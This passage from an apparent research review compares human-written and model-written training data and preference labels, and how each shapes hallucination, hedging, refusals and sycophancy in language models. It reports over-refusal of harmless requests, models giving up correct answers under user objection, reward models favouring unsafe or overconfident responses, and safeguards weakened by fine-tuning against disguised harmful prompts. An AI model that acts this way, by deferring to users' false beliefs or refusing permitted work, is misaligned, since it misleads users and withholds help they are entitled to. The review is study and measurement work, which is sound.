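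The arms weren't perfectly matched, since each fact-based prompt in the third arm had ten sampled answers instead of one, and the self-written answers were surely more predictable as well as more familiar. Training on them may have changed the model less simply because they were more predictable. It also didn't remove the problem, since the pretrained model, given a few example biographies and no tuning, got 53.1 percent of its claims right, more than any of the three arms.

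A smaller test in the same paper used no human writers. Lin and colleagues had a pretrained Llama 2 7B write 500 biographies, once from memory and once with documents from a search tool. The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, with 55.4 percent of claims correct against 39.1 percent. But the model tuned on them scored 35.7 percent, while the one tuned on biographies from memory scored 37.9 percent. Since the same model wrote both sets, the difference in the tuned models' accuracy comes from access to outside facts rather than from authorship.

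DPO made the gap much wider. When the chosen responses were retrieval-based biographies and the rejected ones were written from memory, the score fell to 23.5 percent, with about 35 false claims per biography. When both responses were written from memory and ranked by FActScore, the score rose to 41.6 percent. In the first case, the chosen response was more accurate, but the student could not distinguish true extra details from false ones, so it could only learn to add details. OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, in which a large model's response is always preferred to a small one's, also favor the better-informed model, so they are an obvious place to look for the same effect.

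The judge's criterion also affects how many false claims a model makes. Lin and colleagues applied DPO to the human-trained 70B model, using pairs of its own responses labeled by how well they followed instructions. Its biographies became about a fifth longer, and the number of false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0. When a fact-checking system labeled the pairs instead, false claims fell to 23.9. On the fact-based AlpacaEval prompts, both kinds of labels raised the percentage of correct claims, so whether instruction-following labels help or hurt accuracy depends on the prompts. Mixed results like these are one reason *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still calls the effect of RLHF on false claims debated.

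In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of particular errors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two human-written datasets, Dolly and LIMA (1,000 long answers, many from internet forums), and had experts mark the false or useless phrases in its responses. The experts then searched the training data for each phrase and traced 87 percent of 1,000 such phrases to examples about similar concepts. When asked what causes the northern lights, one model described where to see them, because an answer in Dolly did so.

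With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the experts could trace just 13.9 percent of the phrases to the training data. Schaffelder and Gatt used LoRA throughout their Dolly swap, so they might have seen more borrowed facts with full fine-tuning. But LoRA does not reliably limit the effects of fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues tried it at several sizes, their models still lost most of what they lost with ordinary fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues also did not report how often correct phrases can be traced to the training data, so part of the 87 percent may reflect how much any fully tuned model borrows.

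The one real response swap used GPT-4 to shorten the LIMA answers without changing the prompts. The model tuned on the shorter answers made up fewer facts and scored higher on factuality, though its answers had less depth. Part of the improvement is that shorter responses contain fewer claims. The rest fits the hypothesis, since cutting an answer to its core removes the obscure details first. The edit added no other writer's knowledge, so a team could use it as a control. If shortening the human answers closes the gap with model-written ones, the human writers' extra detail was responsible.

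### What preference labels reward

Demonstrations show a model how to hedge, and preference labels then reward or penalize its hedging. Movva and colleagues describe several features that concern uncertainty and report the length-corrected change in win rate for each.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
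| HH-RLHF | gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points | 24% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
| Community Alignment | says that the answer depends on the individual | +1 point (not significant) | 12% |
| PRISM (the preference dataset) | asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points | 23% |

The features describe different behaviors, so the contrast between them isn't good evidence that some annotators like hedging and others don't. Declining to take sides on abortion is neutrality. Telling a traveler that the best hotel depends on their budget is a reasonable answer, and the person giving it may not be uncertain. Only the HH-RLHF feature explicitly includes uncertainty, and it also includes deflection.

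Combining hedged answers with deflections makes the 14 points hard to interpret. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" gives the user an answer, while "I'm not sure, you could try an atlas" does not. An annotator who wants an answer will reject the second response but may be happy with the first. If most of the 23 percent are deflections, the labels could show a strong penalty even if annotators don't dislike honest doubt. A reward model trained on those labels may still learn to penalize both kinds of response because their wording overlaps, a risk that Movva and colleagues warn about.

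*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) separates the wording from the deflection to some extent, by searching for specific phrases in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Annotators chose responses with uncertain phrases 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than ones with confident phrases such as "I'm certain". But they also chose plain responses 9 percent more often than confident ones. Their preference seems to be for answers that don't comment on their own certainty. (One of the four datasets is synthetic, so the labels aren't all human.)

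There is a second problem, which neither study could avoid. Hedged answers are more often wrong. The same paper had nine models answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty, and 53 percent of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32 percent of the uncertain ones. Imagine an annotator who always picks the correct response, ignores the wording, and flips a coin when both responses are right or both are wrong. Given one confident and one uncertain answer at those rates, this annotator picks the uncertain one

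$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.32 - 0.53) = 0.395$$

or 39.5 percent of the time, with no bias against hedging whatsoever. That is enough to account for a penalty of the size found in the preference data. Movva and colleagues can't correct for it, because their analysis leaves out questions with objectively correct answers.

The penalty on hedging matters to users whatever its cause. In a trivia game in the same paper, 25 people saw only the opening words of an assistant's answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on the answer about 90 percent of the time when the opening was plain or confident, and looked it up about 90 percent of the time when the opening was uncertain. A model that leaves out hedges therefore sounds certain to users, even when its answers contain no expressions of confidence.

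### People, model judges and reward models

A fairer test adds an expression of uncertainty to an answer and changes nothing else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this for five model judges. In one task, the judge received a reference answer and decided whether a response was correct. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response without a reference. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

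| Judge | Correct GPT-4 answer, plain | Same answer, hedged | Correct against incorrect, both plain | Same pair, correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

Every judge picked the correct response less often when it was the hedged one, though the GPT-4 models' accuracy fell by only 5 to 7 points. Hedging can also reverse a comparison between models. The 70B Llama judge chose GPT-4o's responses over GPT-3.5's 58.6 percent of the time, but only 22.8 percent of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's.

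Nine people did the first task, and hedging hardly affected their accuracy, which was 87.3 percent on plain answers and 87.0 percent on hedged ones. This is some evidence that model judges penalize uncertainty more than people do, and none that they penalize it less. The human result is narrow because the people were checking correctness against a reference answer, whereas a preference annotator often has no reference and has to say which response is better. With 100 answers in each group, the test could also have missed a drop of several points. The model judges are old by now, and the larger ones were generally steadier, so the table is weak evidence about the models that label data today.

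Reward models are the next link in the chain. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five of them questions with known answers, each answered plainly and with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward $r$ would follow the order

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five got the last step backward, preferring a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6 percent. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that reward models favor high stated confidence whether or not the response is good. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor vague answers more than people do, which is compatible with these results because a vague answer can avoid commitment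 without expressing doubt.

This can't yet be attributed to the annotators, because the five models trained on different mixtures of human and model labels and nobody has separated the effects of the two. One comparison suggests a cause other than the labels. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence when it had identified the correct answer. Three of the models came from the same pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but were built on different pretrained models. The correlation was 0.35 for the one built on an 8B Llama, 0.18 for an 8B Qwen and 0.07 for a 0.6B Qwen, so the pretrained model made a large difference.

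### A label swap for hedging

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate human from model labels on this point, although most of the parts exist. It needs factual questions with known answers, and a right and a wrong response to each. Each response appears in two otherwise identical versions, one with a phrase expressing uncertainty and the other with a neutral opening of the same length, such as "To answer your question", so that annotators aren't reacting to extra words.

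People and a model judge label the same pairs of answers under the same guidelines. Neither should see the correct answer in the main run, because real preference annotators usually don't. A second run with search tools for both would show whether differences in their labels come from preference or from being unable to check the facts. Deflections should be tested in separate pairs that compare "I don't know" with a hedged answer.

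The results for right and wrong answers need to stay separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people pick the hedged version in 25 percent of pairs with right answers and 60 percent of pairs with wrong ones, while the model judge picks it in 42 percent of both. Over an even mix, the averages are almost identical, at 42.5 percent for people and 42 percent for the judge. But the people's labels reward hedging on wrong answers and discourage it on right ones, while the judge's labels discourage it slightly on both.

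The last step is to train one assistant on each set of labels. The answers should be sampled from the assistant itself before training, so that the wrong ones mark gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues' third model is an example of what happens when they are not. The test then counts hedges on two sets of new questions, those the untrained assistant always answers correctly and those it never does. Labels that teach honest uncertainty should increase hedging on the second set and leave it nearly unchanged on the first.

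## Tracing refusals

To find out how a data source affected a model's refusals, a team has to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how it words its refusals.

### Tests for each kind of refusal

SORRY-Bench is a current test of whether models refuse harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 prompts, 132 of them from SORRY-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B complied at least partly with 8 percent of the prompts, and Qwen3 32B, with reasoning turned on, complied with 38 percent.

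XSTest remains the usual test of whether models refuse harmless requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes it as 250 safe prompts worded much like unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts. Some models now answer so many of the safe prompts that the test leaves little room to measure improvement. In *Just Enough Shifts* (2025), a model trained to refuse less often answered 95 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts but only about 73 percent of those in *OR-Bench* (2024), a newer test of the same kind. The 582 prompts in *EVOREFUSE* (2025) are harder still. Nine models refused them, on average, 85 percent more often than the prompts in the next most effective test.

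The number of refusals also depends on how a study defines refusal. *OR-Bench* includes indirect refusals. Li and colleagues judge refusal by whether the model did the task, since a model can announce a refusal and then comply. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) counts refusals separately from disclaimers added to a completed task. Models in that study refused 6.4 percent of translations and 7.2 percent of summaries in legitimate court work. Three model judges agreed almost perfectly on the refusals but less well on the disclaimers.

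Li and colleagues provide a scheme for coding the wording of refusals, which records the reason a model gives and features such as apologies or offers of other help. About 70 percent of refusals appealed to ethics or harm, 23 percent gave no reason, and most of the rest cited the model's own rules. In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic models apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals. By early 2026, the figure was between 0 and 4 percent. A team that counts refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would therefore miss nearly all of those from recent models, and switching from an old teacher model to a new one could look like a sharp drop in refusals when only the phrasing had changed.

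### What preference labels reward

Movva and colleagues found features related to refusal in several preference datasets. The changes in win rate below are corrected for length.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | answers cautiously, with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 points | 22% |
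| Chatbot Arena | avoids sexual descriptions or role-play | −14 points | 9% |
| Chatbot Arena | gives a generic one-sentence refusal | −8 points | 4% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| PRISM (the preference dataset) | gives an informative answer, not a refusal or a brief acknowledgment | +44 points | 23% |
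| Tülu 3 mixture | fulfills a request that violates content guidelines | +10 points | 15% |

People labeled both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, yet the two sets of labels show opposite preferences about refusals, so human labeling can't explain the difference by itself. The HH-RLHF workers who handled harmful requests were instructed to look for harm, while Arena's visitors vote for whatever they like. The requests differ too. Many of the refusals that Arena's visitors rejected were refusals to write sexual or grotesque fiction, which some people would find less objectionable than help with a crime. Visitors also disliked more than explicit refusals. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained one, the penalty for avoiding sexual content stayed the same.

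Model labels don't consistently favor compliance or harmlessness either. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels in the Tülu 3 mixture, and they favor compliance with requests that break content guidelines, probably because GPT-4o gave no separate rating for harm. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, a model judge labeled pairs for harmlessness, and training on its labels produced a more harmless assistant than training on human labels did. The criterion given to the judge seems to matter more here than whether the judge is a person. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) puts the criterion into explicit rules that a model applies. It reports a good balance of safety and usefulness compared with training on human safety data, though that comparison changes both the judge and the instructions.

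Preferences this strong carry over into trained assistants. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on a model with a safety score of 91.8, using a different preference dataset each time. The score fell to 67.3 with the 2023 Arena data and to 58.1 with the 2024 Arena data, but rose to 93.1 with HH-RLHF. Both Arena sets raised instruction following by more than 6 points, so the data wasn't bad in general.

The safety score averages XSTest with ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from missing refusals. The training method also made a large difference. Training a reward model on the 2023 Arena data and then using PPO lowered safety only to 79.4. Like other comparisons of whole datasets, these runs can't show whether the labels caused the fall.

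### Relabeling the Arena data

To isolate the effect of the labels, Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on Arena comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model ranks the best response first. The model had learned to prefer the unsafe response, so it was right on the safety questions only 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

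They then found the pairs in which one response most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them. With all 1,000 reversed, safety accuracy was 46.2 percent, a gain of 37 percentage points (written as "+37%" in the paper). Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including math and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

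The prompts and responses were the same before and after the relabeling, so the new labels caused the difference. The 1,000 relabeled pairs were a tiny part of a dataset drawn from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. The experiment doesn't test human labels against model labels, because the new labels came from a rule, "prefer the refusal," applied to pairs chosen because people had preferred the opposite. Careful human annotators might have made the same corrections.

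The result also concerns a reward model, not a deployed assistant, whose existing behavior would also affect training. The gap between 67.3 and 79.4 in the runs by Ivison and colleagues shows how much the effect of the same labels on an assistant can vary. Even the repaired reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Testing it on XSTest-style pairs would also be useful, because a model that has learned to prefer refusals might prefer them for harmless requests too.

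Arena votes can influence refusals even if no one trains on the votes, because developers use the site's rankings to compare models. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the ratings with 1,000 labels reversed, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who picks the version with the highest Arena rating may be selecting for fewer refusals.

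### Safeguards after training on human and model answers

The Dolly experiment in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* tests the effect of the response source. Schaffelder and Gatt gave each tuned model 886 plainly harmful requests and 1,120 prompts that placed such requests inside text meant to get around safeguards. A Llama 3.1 70B judge scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 (a refusal or a safe response) to 5, and scored quality separately. They report the share of answers that scored 4 or 5 for harmfulness, which is not quite the reverse of a refusal rate, because a model can comply harmlessly.

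In each cell of the table, the first number is for the plain requests and the second for the disguised ones.

| Source of training responses | 8B model: harmful answers | 8B model: quality | 70B model: harmful answers | 70B model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 1% / 38% | 4.95 / 4.46 | 5% / 14% | 4.80 / 3.56 |
| People | 47% / 54% | 2.79 / 2.70 | 24% / 48% | 3.91 / 3.08 |
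| One small model | 4% / 66% | 4.92 / 4.39 | 8% / 64% | 4.85 / 4.30 |
| Four small models | 2% / 59% | 4.93 / 4.10 | 2% / 40% | 4.87 / 3.81 |
| One medium model | not tested | not tested | 6% / 22% | 4.81 / 3.69 |
| Four medium models | not tested | not tested | 5% / 29% | 4.79 / 3.69 |
| One large model | not tested | not tested | 4% / 30% | 4.80 / 3.69 |
| Four large models | not tested | not tested | 6% / 51% | 4.80 / 4.16 |

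Only training on the human answers did serious damage when the models were tested on plain requests. When the requests were disguised, training on any of the sources weakened both models. The 8B model gave more harmful answers to these disguised requests after training on model-written data than after training on human data, so the ranking of the sources depended on which test was used.

The model-written sources also differ widely from one another. On disguised requests, the 70B model's rate ranges from 22 to 64 percent depending on which models wrote the answers, with the human data in between. Mixing answers from four models helped when those models were small and hurt when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from several large models may give conflicting signals about what to refuse. This explanation is a guess, and with only one training run per condition,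 the pattern itself might not repeat.

Harmful answers are more dangerous when they are coherent, and many of the human-tuned 8B model's were not. When asked for help stealing from an employer, it listed 52 items, most of them nearly identical and none useful. Based on the published shares, only about 34 of its roughly 418 harmful answers to plain requests also scored 4 or more for quality. On the disguised requests, about 20 percent of its answers were both harmful and well written, compared with 35 percent before tuning, so by this measure the human data made the model less dangerous. The share was 46 percent after training on data from four small models and 57 percent after training on data from one.

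The quality scores cover refusals as well as harmful answers, so a high average on the plain requests mostly reflects well-written refusals. The judge is also known to score model-written text higher. On a similar scale, it rated human-written news summaries about 1.06 points below model-written ones. This bias could account for the 0.9-point drop in the 70B model's quality on plain requests after training on human answers, but the 8B model's drop of more than 2 points is too large for the bias to explain.

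The Dolly answers were not examples of refusing or complying with harmful requests. If the human answers weakened the models' safeguards by moving the models further from their starting point, the experiment shows what happens to refusals a model already has, not what a human or model writer teaches when the training data contains refusals. The experiment also didn't test harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models that kept their safeguards were simply more cautious about everything.

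### Inherited refusal wording

Teacher models refuse in recognizable ways. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its own. The Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o write many of its SFT responses, so refusals among them may well have given no reason. Researchers seem not to have measured directly whether student models repeat a particular teacher's phrases. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change only the phrases.

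In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and had a Llama model edit the refusals into several forms. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, after training, complied with harmless requests from XSTest and with two sets of harmful requests.

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless requests | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) |
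|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then a reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The models learned the wording along with the behavior. A model trained on stock refusals answered "How do I blow up a balloon?" with an apology and a warning about harm. The model trained only on reasons explained how to do it. When asked how to blow up a house, that model explained the danger without using a stock refusal phrase.

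The row with the thanks is the most informative, because that opening has nothing to do with safety, yet it lowered compliance with harmless requests by 27 points compared with the reason alone. When a fixed phrase appears only on refusals, the model probably learns to continue it with a refusal, so a suspicious word that makes the phrase likely also leads to a refusal. Varying the phrase recovered only some of the loss, so the refusing words themselves matter as well as their repetition.

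Kim and Kim tested this by attaching the stock refusal only to training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot," compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88 to 72 percent. Compliance also fell for each of the other four words when it was the one chosen. The effect was less specific to the chosen word than they suggest, since compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 60 to 42 percent even when the refusal was attached to one of the other words. Each word had only 50 test requests, so the smallest targeted drop, for "kill," amounts to three requests.

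Pretraining may already link an opening apology to refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that a base OLMo 3 model made to begin with an apology refused both safe and unsafe requests, including one about stopping a Python process. It refused more selectively when given a different opening, learned from examples of reasoning. Kim and Kim also saw their pattern without training, when they put two example refusals in the prompt. Llama complied with 52 percent of harmless requests when the examples contained a stock refusal and a reason, and 81 percent when they contained only the reason.

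When comparing human and model writers, the writer's wording habits can therefore matter more than the writer's judgment. Suppose a teacher model and a group of contractors refuse the same requests, but the teacher opens every refusal the same way while the contractors each use their own words. A student model trained on the teacher's refusals would probably refuse more harmless requests than one trained on the contractors' refusals. Varying the teacher's wording, or instructing it to give the reason first, might remove the difference.

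Dropping the refusal sentence made Mistral 7B slightly more likely to comply with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. Compliance was 0 percent with stock refusals and reasons, 6 percent with reasons alone, and 8 percent when the reasons named the act. On four tests with disguised requests, dropping the sentence made no consistent difference.

### The safety prompts or the writer

Changing the wording while keeping the prompts fixed raised Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 39 to 80 percent. Refusals of harmless requests therefore don't depend only on which safety prompts the data contains. An and colleagues found that base models can even learn to refuse from refusals alone, with the requests deleted.

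The prompts also affect how often a model refuses. *EVOREFUSE* reports training a Llama 3.1 8B assistant on 3,000 examples built around harmless requests that look harmful. This cut unnecessary refusals by about 30 percent with SFT and 46 percent with DPO, and the model remained safe. Some methods can work with far fewer prompts. *Just Enough Shifts* adjusts a model's internal representations, and average compliance with harmless requests was 89.7 percent with 10 such prompts and 90.5 percent with 50. The results hardly depended on which benchmark the prompts came from.

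*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives a reason why a few prompts could have so much effect. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it wrongly refuses lie between the harmful requests and the ordinary ones. Giving less weight to the harmful training examples nearest to them reduced the unnecessary refusals. Training data with no harmless examples in that region doesn't establish where refusals should stop, whether a person or a model wrote them.

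None of these experiments varies the prompts and the human or model writer together. A direct test would have people and a teacher model write refusals to the same harmful requests, then train two students on each writer's refusals, one with harmless lookalike requests added and one without. If the difference between writers disappears when the lookalikes are added, the prompts are easier to fix than the writer. Copying could be measured by finding the five most common openings in each writer's refusals and counting how often each student begins with them. A third arm, with the teacher's refusals reworded but its decisions unchanged, would separate the effect of its phrasing from the effect of its choices about what to refuse.

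## Tracing sycophancy

Three common explanations are given for why assistants agree with users too readily. Human annotators may prefer responses that agree with them, and training may exaggerate that preference. Teacher models may already be sycophantic and pass the habit on to student models. Or a model may learn sycophancy from pretraining text and demonstrations, before it sees any preference pairs. All three could be true at once, but each suggests changing a different part of the data.

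Sycophancy covers several behaviors. A model may abandon a right answer when the user objects, side with an opinion the user has stated, or praise a bad poem. The same training can make one of these more common and another less common, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

### Human labels that reward agreement

The best-known evidence against human labels comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

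Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human label:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

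Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A shows feature $i$ more strongly, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3 percent of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percent, and being truthful also improved that chance.

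A preference for agreement is worrying only when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right is a good answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. A model grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

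| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because it is strong when the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose visitors favored agreement most when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly favored disagreement. People labeled all three datasets, so the setting seems to matter here, as it did for refusals. These differences are unadjusted, so the more agreeable response may have been better in other ways.

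Model judges don't obviously do better than human annotators. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more agreeable version of a response far more often than people did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge whose rubric either stressed or played down a value such as empathy or supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the rubric that stressed the value gave inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. Still, a team that replaces its annotators with a judge told to reward empathy may get more sycophancy.

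### How training magnifies a small preference

A gap of 10 points in the labels sounds too small to produce an assistant that caves in constantly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it could. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$. The ideal solution makes each response more or less likely according to its reward:

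$$\pi_\kappa(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\kappa r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how strongly training favors high rewards and corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the DPO loss. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\kappa r}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the rest, so that $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. After training, the agreeing share is $p\,m_1/Z$, and the change is

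$$\frac{p\,m_1}{Z} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, so such a model is partly protected against this increase.

The rewards come from the labels. A reward model assumes that an agreeing response $y_1$ beats a correcting response $y_0$ with probability $P = \sigma(r_1 - r_0)$, which rearranges to

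$$r_1 - r_0 = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If the reward model fits the labels perfectly, averaging the right-hand side over these mixed pairs gives the average reward advantage of agreement. When the push toward high rewards is weak, sycophancy rises if this average is positive and falls if it is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators pick the agreeing response in 55 percent of mixed pairs, whichever two responses they compare. Its reward advantage is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time and $\kappa$ is 10, the weight of each agreeing response grows by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the others, and the agreeing share becomes

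$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.4}{0.2 \times 7.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.65$$

A 55 percent preference has raised agreement from 20 percent to 65 percent. If the model had started at 1 percent, the same preference would have raised agreement to only 7 percent. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, but it moves agreement in the same direction.

Counting wins isn't enough to predict that direction, though. If the agreeing response has a 60 percent chance of winning in nine tenths of the mixed pairs and a 1 percent chance in the rest, it wins 54 percent overall. But its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, because the few pairs it almost always loses outweigh the many it wins narrowly, so weak optimization would make the model less sycophantic. The gaps in HH-RLHF and Arena are win counts, so they don't show whether training on those labels would make a model more or less sycophantic.

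To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then sampled several responses from an assistant and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the assistant more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

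This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the change in behavior. It is much weaker evidence that the sycophancy came from human annotators, since the reward models favored correction on most prompts and the experiment didn't trace their scores back to human or model labels. Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results when they optimized responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, with some forms of sycophancy increasing and others decreasing.

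Shapira et al. also conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. HH-RLHF and Arena both work this way. Community Alignment does too, at least in part, but its gap is close to zero, so the conjecture is doubtful as a full explanation. A label swap in which other people judge the same pairs would be an easy test.

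### Teacher models that pass it on

In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the large Qwen model wrote the chosen response, the small one wrote the rejected response, and nobody judged either. If sycophancy rises after training on these pairs, annotators' preference for agreement can't be the direct cause.

Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers the model abandoned, averaged over the objections.

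| Starting model | Further training | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | none | 12.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | DPO on the full preference data | 31.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | DPO on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | DPO, large Qwen chosen, small Qwen rejected | 38.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | DPO, small Qwen chosen, large Qwen rejected | 0.6% |
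| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | more SFT, on the chosen responses only | 21.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | none | 11.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO on the same prompts, large Qwen chosen, small Qwen rejected | 27.0% |

(For the pairs with the large Qwen model chosen, the paper's main text gives 35 percent. The 38.1 comes from its detailed results.)

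The two runs on the Qwen pairs use identical prompts and responses, with only the chosen and rejected labels swapped, yet the student abandons 38 percent of its right answers in one run and almost none in the other. Reversing the labels is not a remedy, however, because the reversed student learned to write like a very weak model. Its accuracy on the full question set fell to 39 percent, from 56 percent before DPO, and about a fifth of its replies contained no recognizable answer.

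The Tülu 3 runs show that the effect doesn't depend on OLMo's prompts or its starting model. GPT-4o labeled most of Tülu 3's own pairs, and the responses in them come from a large pool of models. DPO on these pairs made the model slightly less sycophantic, while DPO on new responses from the two Qwen models to the same prompts more than doubled the rate of sycophancy.

#### The ratio between the teachers

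If sycophancy comes from the teachers, more sycophantic teachers should produce more sycophantic students. Blank et al. trained 15 more students on pairs from different teachers, with both teachers always from the same model family. They compared each student's sycophancy rate with the logarithm of the ratio between its two teachers' rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $C$ wrote the chosen responses and $R$ the rejected ones. This log-ratio explained 76 percent of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$).

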